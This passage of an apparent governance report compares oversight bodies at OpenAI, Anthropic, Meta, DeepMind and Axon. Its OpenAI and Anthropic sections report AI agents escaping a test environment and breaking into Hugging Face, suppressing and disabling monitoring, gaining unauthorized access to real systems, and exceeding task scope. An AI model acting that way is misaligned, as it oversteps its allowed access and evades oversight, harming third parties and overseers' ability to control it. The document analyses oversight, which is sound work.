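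Research teams also cause some of the delay in board review. At UCSF, close to half of the time before approval was spent waiting for the research team to respond. A group that included Elaine Larson of Columbia University examined 33 studies from 2019 that needed at least two full board reviews, along with 244 that went through faster. Larson blamed most delays on applications that didn't describe the research adequately, according to Relias Media's *Quality Improvement Project Reveals Reasons for Long IRB Approval Process*. Some consent forms made no sense to people without medical training, and sending those back protects subjects even though it takes time.

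These replies come mostly from people who run or study review boards, and researchers might answer that the boards ask for too much. The two sides could settle part of the argument by counting the days a submission spends with the board separately from the days it spends with the investigator, as Boston University's *IRB Review Times and User Satisfaction* (2026) does. Other overseers could do the same and also ask outside experts to judge a sample of the proposals they refused or delayed.

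If a board refuses a study, the researcher could also have a right to appeal to a second, equally qualified board, which would have to see the first board's reasons. This would correct some bad refusals without giving university officials a way around the board. Automatic approval after a deadline would be riskier, because a team could then improve its chances of approval by submitting a confusing file and answering questions slowly.

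## OpenAI's board and its Safety and Security Committee

In November 2023, OpenAI's board of directors dismissed the chief executive and had to take him back within five days. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit company. Its directors had a duty to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the work people do) benefits all of humanity. Investors had no vote on who sat on the board.

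### The dismissal of November 2023

The board had six members, including the chief executive, Sam Altman. On Friday, November 17, four of the other five voted to remove him. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board but gave no examples.

Helen Toner, one of the four directors who removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, gave some of their reasons in a podcast interview six months later. She said that the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter and that Altman hadn't told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund. She also said he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they couldn't tell how well those processes worked. Altman disputed her account. He described ChatGPT as a low-key research preview that used a model that had been available for months, and OpenAI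 said he had no financial interest in the fund.

Some of the directors' evidence was secondhand. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and another of the four, testified in 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman for the independent directors. Most of its screenshots came from one executive, Mira Murati. He hadn't checked some of the claims with the people they concerned. He said he had fully believed the claims at the time and only later realized that he didn't know them firsthand.

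After Altman's return, new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to review his removal. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024, but not the full report. The lawyers concluded that the old board had acted because it had lost trust in Altman, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They found that the board had the right to remove him, but that his conduct didn't require it. They also found that the directors had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond.

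The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Toner complained that the board couldn't find out how well the company was handling safety. Directors who lack that information may have good reason to distrust a chief executive even if they can't name a dangerous product.

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but the staff and Microsoft could keep the decision from lasting. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to quit and join Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI and was offering them jobs. If they had all left, the board would have controlled a company with almost no staff. Many employees also expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put that deal in doubt.

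The directors made their position worse by explaining so little. Employees heard mainly from Altman's supporters that weekend. Toner later said that the directors had kept their plan secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them. They may have been right, but the secrecy left them with no public case and few allies when the staff revolted. Of the four directors, only Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, stayed on the board; the others soon left.

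The argument reached court in May 2026, when a jury heard a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, who accused Altman of betraying the charity. Piedmont Exedra reported that a director who had voted to dismiss Altman, a former safety employee and an expert on nonprofit governance all suggested that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission. The jury sided with Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The verdict doesn't settle whether the old board had enough information to do its job.

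Dismissing a chief executive is a clumsy way to stop one risky product. Briefly delaying the product threatens employees' jobs and shares much less than dismissal does, so they have less reason to fight it.

### A committee that can delay a release

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as one of its members. He left when the board made the committee independent that September. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) named as chair Zico Kolter, a professor who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were D'Angelo, retired general Paul Nakasone, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

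Along with the full board, the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Company leaders would brief it on the safety tests of each major model. It would also get regular technical reports, including on problems after release, and meet people from the safety and security teams.

These arrangements gave the committee more information than a file before each meeting would. A member who talks regularly to safety researchers can learn which results worry them. But all of this information came through the company, and OpenAI's announcement didn't mention any staff for the committee or a right to search test records.

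### The agreements with two attorneys general

According to Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, the structure OpenAI proposed in December 2024 would have left the nonprofit to do charitable work, with no explicit role in AI safety. State attorneys general could object because they supervise charities. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity.

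OpenAI changed its plan under pressure from California and Delaware. In October 2025, both states agreed not to oppose a structure in which the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors. On safety and security issues, those directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests.

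The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the committee several powers and sources of support, but leaves some important details open.

| Term | What it provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Approval right | The company must sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security | Which actions need approval, and what happens if the committee doesn't act |
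| Mitigation measures | The committee can require them, up to halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it | Whether the committee can stop an internal test |
| Observer rights | The chair can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and gets the information its directors get | Anything managers don't tell directors |
| Personnel and resources | The company must supply what the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge | How much of this goes to the committee |
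| Notice to the state | The nonprofit must tell the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority | Whether anyone must report a dispute between the committee and the company |

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) has a similar list, which describes the committee as a critical decision maker and specifies that the nonprofit will have access to the company's research, models and employees.

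The committee's approval right could be as strong as an institutional review board's if OpenAI can't go ahead with a model until the committee approves it. It would be weaker if OpenAI can go ahead unless the members object. The contract should specify which rule applies. OpenAI hasn't published it, but the attorney general is entitled to a copy.

The clause on resources is unusually generous to the nonprofit. If the nonprofit and the company disagree about what the nonprofit needs, the nonprofit's board decides. Hospital ethics committees lack that right. But the right belongs to the whole nonprofit board, most of whose members also sit on the company's board, so a committee that wanted ten analysts would need the other directors' support.

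The chair's observer rights have a similar limit. Kolter sees what the company's directors see and can ask questions at their meetings, but if managers leave an incident out of the board papers, he won't learn of it through those rights. The nonprofit could use its right of access to employees and technology to investigate, though someone would need the time to do it.

California can take a dispute about the agreement to court, which gives the committee stronger outside support than most part-time overseers have. But the attorney general may still not hear about a problem. The agreement provides for the attorney general to meet senior managers every quarter and members of the nonprofit's Mission and Strategy Committee twice a year, but not for regular meetings with the safety committee. British nuclear operators, by contrast, must tell their regulator when they intend to reject a safety committee's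 advice.

Critics doubted that the nonprofit would use its powers. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that Kolter, who leads the committee, declined to say whether it had ever halted or changed a release, saying its proceedings were confidential. He also said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had.

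### Kolter's testimony about delays

In May 2026, Kolter testified about the committee at the Musk trial. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes his testimony that the committee had twice formally requested a delay of models. He said it had also caused delays many other times by asking for information or more data before its final review, and that the company had not pushed back.

This sworn testimony is the best public evidence that the committee affects decisions, and it partly answers Weissman's criticism. It also suggests that the company waits for the committee's final review before releasing a model, since a request for data could hardly have delayed a release otherwise. That arrangement would let the committee insist on an answer without proving that a model is dangerous.

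Kolter's quoted testimony doesn't identify the models, the dangers or the length of the delays, so readers can't judge from it how much the delays mattered. A two-day wait for a missing table would be very different from a two-month wait for a new safeguard. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it asked for things they could easily do. Kolter was also describing his own committee's work in a case against OpenAI.

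After releasing a delayed model, OpenAI could publish a short record of the delay, with dates and the general reason, but withhold technical details that would help attackers. Outsiders could then see whether the company had changed the model or only given the committee more documents.

### Who works for the committee

Lawyers at two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode, published the Not For Private Gain critique in September 2026, after the worst of OpenAI's known safety incidents. They credited the committee with the delays, but found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

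The OpenAI Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, to work on grants and general operations. In September it had no chief executive. The critics couldn't see the contract under which the company provides support, so some OpenAI employees may help the committee without a public announcement. The critics are campaigners with a long-running dispute with OpenAI, but the company could easily correct them on this point by publishing how many staff the committee has and who can dismiss them.

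At the trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave a different view of the nonprofit's role. When asked, he indicated that it had no staff dedicated to AI safety research. He called it a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that ensures safety.

It makes sense for the company to do the safety research, because its researchers have the models and the computers. An analyst working for the committee could still check that research against the raw test results.

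Managers can also reorganize the company teams the committee depends on. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had in July disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Even if OpenAI is right, the committee would be less vulnerable to such changes if it had a few analysts of its own.

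The Foundation can afford to hire analysts. In March 2026, it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the next year. If each analyst cost $1 million in total, ten would take 1% of that. Under the agreement, the Foundation could also ask the company to provide staff for free, though they would be on loan from management.

### Who knew what before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The timeline below comes from the Not For Private Gain critique, which draws on OpenAI's reports and news coverage.

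| Date in 2026 | What people knew or did |
|---|---|
| May | An OpenAI team noticed that agents in separate tests were exchanging messages, but didn't understand the significance |
| June 27 | Incident responders connected suspicious activity to the tests and advised that stopping them "was not required" |
| July 4 | The agents' activity crashed an internal server, which staff then repaired |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
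| July 16 | Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible |
| August 26 | OpenAI published a technical report, and two outside research groups published their own investigation |

OpenAI took about a week to realize that its own models had carried out the attack. The company's systems for monitoring the models' written reasoning weren't running on these tests.

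What the committee knew before the attack is not public. If managers told its members about the earlier warnings and the members agreed that the tests could continue, the committee would need better technical advice. If managers told them nothing until Hugging Face had found the intruders, it would need a rule requiring managers to report such events.

A veto over releases wouldn't have helped, because OpenAI wasn't releasing anything. The committee's job also covers model development, and its authority to require mitigation measures might have let it suspend the tests, but it would first have had to know that something was wrong. Only three days passed between the server crash and the restart, starting on a Saturday that was also Independence Day. To act in that time, a committee of people with other jobs would have needed an immediate call rather than a paper for its next meeting.

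An earlier report might not have been enough, because the company's own specialists saw the messages in May and missed their meaning, much as federal inspectors did with the rust at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. By July 4 the warning was much clearer. An expert such as Kolter could have asked why agents in a supposedly isolated test could crash the server, and whether the repair had removed the cause. Nobody can know whether OpenAI would then have kept the tests closed.

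OpenAI announced that the committee would oversee its investigation of the incident. The committee was a natural choice, since its members are the directors responsible for safety. But a full investigation should also cover what managers told the committee and what its members did about it, and someone outside the committee should handle that part.

### The Astra model

While investigating the attack, OpenAI was preparing a more capable model called Astra. Its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether models are safe to develop and release, has a "Critical" level for the most dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, 2026, put Astra at that level for cybersecurity. Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding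 each step.

The critics pointed out that the framework did not set out safeguards for models at this level. OpenAI had planned to add them before any model reached it, but had not updated the framework since April 2025. In August, OpenAI paused some work on Astra until it could move that work to more secure systems, and promised to update the framework. It restarted its largest training run on August 28.

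OpenAI made a real sacrifice by pausing the work, which counts in its favor. But the lack of a standard was still a problem for the committee. Part-time members can check a model against a list of required safeguards fairly quickly, but they have a much harder time judging a list that managers are still writing while a product waits for release.

Later in September, OpenAI decided not to release a version called GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Kobie (2026) reported in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that the model had not stayed within the scope of its tasks.

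The committee's part in this decision is not public either. It may have asked for the delay, or managers may have held the model back because they expected the committee to object. They could also have made the same choice if the committee didn't exist. The episode shows that OpenAI sometimes stops a release for safety reasons, but it can't be counted with the two delays Kolter described.

### Paul Christiano joins the committee

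On September 9, 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano was joining its board and the safety committee. From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He later founded a nonprofit research group and worked for the US government on testing advanced models.

Christiano's appointment gives the committee a second expert in machine learning, one who knows OpenAI from the inside and has long warned about catastrophic risks. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. The agreements required the appointment, within a year, of a second director who served only on the nonprofit's board, and his appointment met that requirement about six weeks early. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical scorecard on the restructuring, notes that the other nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit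 on both boards.

Christiano is also a senior technical adviser at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Foundation said that in that role he would stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. This removes an obvious conflict of interest, but he remains a part-time overseer, and the announcement doesn't mention any staff to work with him.

### Employees and outside assessors

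In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the committee and two other advisory groups. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they warned that the way OpenAI had handled their dismissals was making colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, one of the outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack, and Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

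The letter gives only the dismissed employees' side. They denied leaking to the press and said they had followed the company's rules as they understood them. The committee couldn't judge the dismissals from the letter alone, but it could look into their effect on other staff without first deciding who was right. An outside interviewer could speak in confidence to 40 randomly chosen safety employees within a week or two. If many had become afraid to report problems, the committee would be losing one of its best sources of information.

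The researchers also asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety groups work inside the company. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would do so. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which Transluce staff will work at OpenAI's offices, review how well the company tests for behavior such as deception, and publish some of what they learn.

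Altman had promised outside researchers access like that of employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports complaints from AI safety researchers that the program fell far short of this. The program is still useful, because specialists who examine the tests themselves may notice weaknesses that a briefing would omit. But six weeks is too short to follow many problems from discovery to repair. The committee would gain more if the assessors could take their concerns straight to its members without asking managers first.

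### More incidents and a lawsuit

In October, OpenAI also reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring. On November 16, the day OpenAI announced its outside assessors, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company and the Foundation. According to the complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI had acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

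The public record does not show how many of those incidents reached the committee, or how soon. OpenAI may have told its directors about all of them in confidence. If the members knew only what was public, they heard about at most a third.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. It alleges that the company answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. No court has tested these allegations yet. If they are true, even a state official with subpoenas and a team of lawyers had trouble getting the full record, so a few part-time directors might not get it by asking.

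OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit singled out the company over a challenge that every major AI developer had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and its new framework for identifying misbehavior by agents (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Outsiders know as much as they do about the weeks before the attack because of the published reports. The reports are less useful for judging the committee, because most of what it knew and did is still not public.

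OpenAI's annual public report could fill some of this gap. The California agreement requires the company to report at least once a year on progress toward its mission, which made the first report due around late October 2026. OpenAI hadn't published one by September, and it is unclear whether it has since. The agreement doesn't require the report to cover the committee, but the critics want it to include the committee's staff and budget, what managers told the committee about incidents, and when the committee delayed a model. Few of these facts would reveal trade secrets or help a hacker.

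### How well equipped the committee is

The table sets out the public record on six things the committee needs. The judgments are provisional because OpenAI keeps much of the relevant information private.

| Need | Public record by early December 2026 | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Part-time directors; their hours are not public | Probably too little for frequent incidents |
| Staff | No public sign of dedicated staff as of September | Weak |
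| Money | A wealthy Foundation, and a company that must supply resources free | Strong, if the nonprofit board asks for them |
| Access | Briefings, contact with safety teams and the chair's right to directors' information | Good for a board committee, but no published right to search raw test records |
| Notice | Review of major releases; no published deadline for reporting incidents | Good before a release, uncertain during testing |
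| Power | Can require mitigation measures and halt a release; two formal requests for delay | Strong |

The committee's power compares well with that of most bodies that check risky technical work. It can stop a release, its chair has testified that the company accepted its delays, and a binding agreement with state officials protects its authority. The 2023 board could dismiss the chief executive, but it had no way to hold back a single model with as little disruption.

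The committee is probably weakest between releases. Agents can do damage during a test that managers regard as routine, and the public record doesn't show that managers must tell anyone outside management within a day. A written rule could require managers to call the committee whenever an agent leaves its test environment or disables monitoring, even if they think they have fixed the problem. For this to work, someone who knows what to ask would have to be available to take those calls.

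The committee's members may be one vote short of a majority on the Foundation's board, which could ask the company for staff. If the four earlier members have stayed, Christiano makes five, and a majority is six of the 11 directors. Under the California agreement, the Foundation's board would have the final say if the company objected to a reasonable request.

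## Anthropic's trust and other outside bodies at technology companies

OpenAI's safety committee can hold back a single model, but Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has to act mainly through the directors it chooses. Meta, DeepMind and Axon have also set up outside bodies, which differ in their funding, access and power.

### How the trust works

When it announced the trust in 2023, Anthropic argued that corporate law pushes directors to put stockholders first, because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can legally weigh the public's interests against profit, but the public has no way to hold them to account. Anthropic expected AI to affect many people who never deal with the company, and it wanted some directors to answer to someone who would consider those people's interests.

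Anthropic therefore gave the trust a special class of stock, Class T, with the right to elect and remove certain directors. This stock carries no economic rights, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public.

The trust gained its power in steps. Morley, Berger and Simmerman helped draft the original plan as Anthropic's outside lawyers, and describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust would first elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years. The slow start gave the company time to correct mistakes in an untried design. The board has since grown to seven seats, and the trust fills four.

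Most changes to the 2023 design needed the trustees' agreement, but a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust or its powers without it. The required majority would rise as the trust grew more powerful. Anthropic called the provision a failsafe and reasoned that few people get such a structure right on the first try. Trustees who angered nearly all the stockholders could therefore lose their powers.

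### Whether the trust can stop a release

Anthropic filed its registration statement four days after Bilanz reported that the trust could block major decisions. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes 33 exhibits, including the trust agreement, which had been secret until the filing.

Little in the filing suggests that the trust has a general veto. The trust can choose directors but has no vote on the other matters that normally go to stockholders. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out that the filing also denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy.

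Before the share sale, the trust did have one direct veto. As loops explains, nobody could convert its Class T stock into ordinary stock without its consent. It was also entitled to advance notice of certain steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of most of the company's shares. The trustees could then ask their directors to oppose them.

To stop a release that management wants, the trustees would have to learn of the danger and persuade the directors they chose. If those directors refused, the trustees could remove them, find replacements and wait for the new directors to vote. Replacing directors could work against a company that neglected safety for a year, but it is far too slow to stop a model due out in two weeks.

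The trust can take months to replace a director. Jay Kreps, whom it had chosen for Anthropic's board, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty on October 7. Directors chosen by the trust had been a majority only since Narasimhan joined the board in April. Kreps's resignation left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could normally break a tie, so the trust had lost its working majority after a few weeks.

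The two groups may seldom vote against each other, since the founders created the trust and its directors have to consider the company's interests as well as the public's. But a vacancy matters most when the two groups disagree, and the trustees can't predict when that will be.

The trust may have more influence over releases through the board's safety and risk committee. The committee's two members in October, Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, both hold seats that the trust fills. If the committee can delay a model, as OpenAI's can, the trust's choice of directors matters much more.

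Anthropic has also given the trustees information about releases through its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. Under the 2024 version, the chief executive and another senior official decided whether a model's existing safeguards were good enough. If they decided to go ahead, they first had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and the trust. The trustees could then object, but the release didn't need their approval.

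### The February 2026 change

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models. It argued that stopping while less careful rivals went ahead could make the world less safe.

The earlier policy let the board approve such changes after consulting the trust, so the trustees had a right to be heard but no vote. Their directors weren't yet a majority, so they couldn't have outvoted the others. Either the trustees objected and failed to save the commitment, or they agreed with the company, in which case the episode is little evidence of how much power they had.

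Anthropic had not restored the commitment by October, when the trust had the right to fill four seats. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that Anthropic would slow frontier AI development only as part of an industry-wide effort. If the trust disagreed with this approach, it could choose directors who favored a unilateral pause, but they might take office long after Anthropic had released the model that caused the concern.

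### The trustees and what they can find out

Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the only one of the five original trustees still serving. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson were leaving and that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, was joining. Ben Bernanke joined in July and the astrophysicist Chris Stubbs in October. The trust had three members instead of five for most of the time between the January and October announcements.

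The original trustees included Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who now sits on OpenAI's safety committee, but none of the four trustees in October 2026 had made a career in AI safety research. Mowshowitz describes the trust as a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Stubbs has relevant experience, because he uses AI tools daily in his research and belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defense and technology. He may be well placed to question a weak experiment, but the trustees would need specialist help to find flaws in a model's safety tests.

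Cuéllar left the trust in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, as Kahn reported. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job influenced his work as a trustee, but a trustee who hopes to join the company has a reason to avoid a fight with its executives. A two-year ban on trustees joining the company would reduce that risk, but it would also deter some good candidates.

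Anthropic says the trustees are paid only for their time and service. They serve one-year terms, and managers can't dismiss them. But the trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive before choosing a new member, which gives managers a chance to argue against a candidate they expect to be difficult.

An agreement with the company gives the trustees broad rights to request information and resources that would reasonably help them do their job. Anthropic can refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid clearly unreasonable effort that far exceeds the benefit to the trust. The effort standard favors the trustees, because managers can't reject a request just for being inconvenient.

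The trustees could use these rights to see raw test results, or to ask for an analyst to read them. But neither Anthropic's 2023 description nor the lawyers' account mentions staff who work for the trustees, or a fixed budget for hiring any. A Delaware trust institution serves as an administrative trustee, but its narrow duties mainly keep the arrangement under Delaware law. An analyst supplied by Anthropic would face the usual problems of staff lent by management.

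The trustees also can't ask about an incident they haven't heard of. Anthropic reported on July 30 that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents. Advance notice of changes to the company's stock or the transfer of a model wouldn't have alerted the trustees to any of these incidents.

If the trustees neglect their duties, the company can go to court to enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. The trust exists partly to protect the public, but the lawyers' account doesn't mention any way for the public to enforce it. At OpenAI, by contrast, California's attorney general can enforce an agreement that protects the safety committee's authority.

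### The founders' share and the critics

Early critics worried that large investors could form the supermajority needed to override the trust. The share structure in the 2026 filing reduces that danger but gives the founders more power. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders will hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Employees will hold another special class of stock, with votes on a few matters. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

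At OpenAI in 2023, employees who threatened to leave helped reverse the board's decision to dismiss the chief executive. Anthropic's employees and founders could resist the trust in the same way, and if Mowshowitz is right, they would also have a legal way to resist it. Under one exhibit, any employee who joins a competitor loses the special voting stock. That might discourage employees from leaving, but it wouldn't stop those who stay from voting against the trust.

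The founders' control also helps the trust. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that Anthropic will spend its first years as a public company asking investors for patience while it burns through billions of dollars. Impatient investors can't easily remove directors who delay a profitable model if the founders and the trust control every seat. But this protection helps safety only while the founders or the trustees are willing to accept the delay.

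According to KSL, Nasdaq's rules treat Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the trust elects most of its directors. A controlled company doesn't need a fully independent committee to nominate directors, and Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. The trust still makes the final choice for its own four seats.

Other critics doubt that formal powers would settle a serious dispute. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the trust and the board weak, opaque and open to investors' influence. A comment on *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* warns that the events at OpenAI showed how far real power in an AI company can differ from power on paper. Publishing the trust agreement answers part of the complaint about secrecy, but it can't show how the founders would react if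 the directors chosen by the trustees tried to stop an important model.

ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) quotes Cornell professor Sarah Kreps, who thinks the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. The trust has used its power to appoint several experienced directors. Appointing a director whom executives also welcome is weak evidence of independence, although a company can welcome good directors too. Stronger evidence would be a costly decision that the trust's directors carried through despite executives' opposition.

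### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta gave its Oversight Board a much clearer job. Users of Facebook and Instagram can appeal to the board when the company removes a post or leaves one up, and Meta must carry out the board's decision on that post unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend policy changes, which Meta is free to reject.

Meta funds its Oversight Board through a separate trust, to which it committed $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. Meta's managers therefore can't cut off the board's money after one unwelcome decision, although the board will eventually need Meta to contribute more. The board has its own full-time staff, but its members have other jobs. The New Yorker reported in 2021 that members earned six-figure salaries for about 15 hours' work a week.

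Even with these resources, the board could decide only a tiny share of disputes. Users submitted about 524,000 cases between October 2020 and June 2021, and the board had decided fewer than 20 by then. It tried to choose cases that raised wider questions, but it had to rely on Meta for information about patterns across millions of posts.

In September 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported on cross-check, a program in which Facebook gave posts by celebrities, politicians and other prominent users extra review before removing them. The program covered 5.8 million users in 2020, some of whom had in effect been exempt from the rules. The newspaper had internal documents from Frances Haugen, a former employee.

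The board had already asked about cross-check while considering Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump. Facebook hadn't mentioned the program when it referred the case, and later told the board that cross-check affected only a small number of decisions. After the newspaper report, Facebook admitted that this statement could seem misleading. In October 2021, the board said the company had "not been fully forthcoming".

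By the board's count, Facebook fully answered 130 of 156 questions about early cases (83%), partly answered 12 and declined to answer 14. These answers did little to protect the board from being misled, or from missing a program too obscure to ask about. A right to search the company's records, or confidential interviews with the staff who ran cross-check, might have revealed the program's size much earlier.

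After the board complained, Meta asked it to review the whole program. The board made 32 recommendations in December 2022, and Meta agreed to adopt 26 at least in part. Publicity helped the board get information and bring about some changes, but the most important disclosure came from an employee and a newspaper.

In 2023, the board ordered Meta to remove a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence. It also made a nonbinding recommendation to suspend his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend the accounts.

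In January 2025, Meta ended its fact-checking program in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. In April, the Oversight Board complained that Meta had announced the changes hastily and departed from its usual procedure. The board's power to order a single post restored or removed does not give it a say over the rules that apply to billions of posts.

### DeepMind Health's reviewers

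DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, supplied hospitals with Streams, an app that warned doctors about patients with kidney injuries. In 2016 it asked nine public figures to review its health business. Julian Huppert, a former member of Parliament, chaired the group, which included the editor of The Lancet. The reviewers were unpaid and met four times a year.

The reviewers had wide access to the business and a budget for their own investigations. They hired security specialists to test DeepMind's systems and published annual reports, but they could not block a product or a contract.

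The reviewers also started after the most controversial decision had been made, so they could criticize how the project began but could not review it beforehand. In 2015, the Royal Free hospital trust in London had agreed to share patients' records with DeepMind for the app. In July 2017, Britain's data protection regulator found that the hospital trust had broken the law by providing the records of about 1.6 million patients.

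In their second report, in June 2018, the reviewers raised the more fundamental question of how DeepMind Health could keep its promises if Alphabet later told it to break them. That November, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google. DeepMind said the panel had overseen a British business and probably wouldn't suit a global one, and the panel closed.

The reviewers had identified the risk and published it, which is about as much as an advisory body can do. But the people they advised didn't control the decision. Alphabet could reorganize the business without asking the panel, and the panel had no contract that stayed in force after the move. An overseer of one division also needs an agreement with the parent company, especially one that requires a new owner to keep the overseer or replace it with an equivalent body.

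### Axon's ethics board

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, created an AI ethics board in 2018. Its members were outside experts in fields such as policing, civil rights and computer science, and the Policing Project at New York University's law school provided staff. The board advised Axon on products still in development.

The board had an early success in 2019, when it recommended against putting face recognition on body cameras and Axon agreed not to sell it. One of the board's reasons was that the technology was less accurate for some groups of people.

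In 2022, Axon asked the board about a small trial of drones that carried Tasers. Police would have used them only where they might otherwise have fired a gun. The board voted 8–4 against it. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a much larger plan to put such drones in schools.

The board learned of the announcement only days beforehand and asked Axon to wait. Smith went ahead on June 2, and the board objected publicly that day. Axon paused the project on June 5, and at about the same time nine of the board's 12 members announced that they were resigning because they had lost faith in the company as a partner.

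The public objection, the resignations and wider criticism all came within a few days, so nobody can measure their separate effects. Together they probably influenced Axon, which had announced the plan with great confidence less than a week earlier. The project was also easy to pause because Axon had no product to sell yet and no customers waiting for one.

The ethics board's earlier success outlasted the board itself, until December 2025, when police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that could recognize about 7,000 people on a watch list. Barry Friedman, who had chaired the board but could now comment only as an outsider, worried that the company was moving ahead without enough public debate or outside review.

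### The four bodies compared

| | Anthropic's trust | Meta's Oversight Board | DeepMind Health's reviewers | Axon's ethics board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | For time and service; no stock | Six-figure salaries reported in 2021 | None | Unclear |
| Staff | None mentioned in the 2023 accounts | Its own full-time staff | Outside specialists for particular tasks | University policing group |
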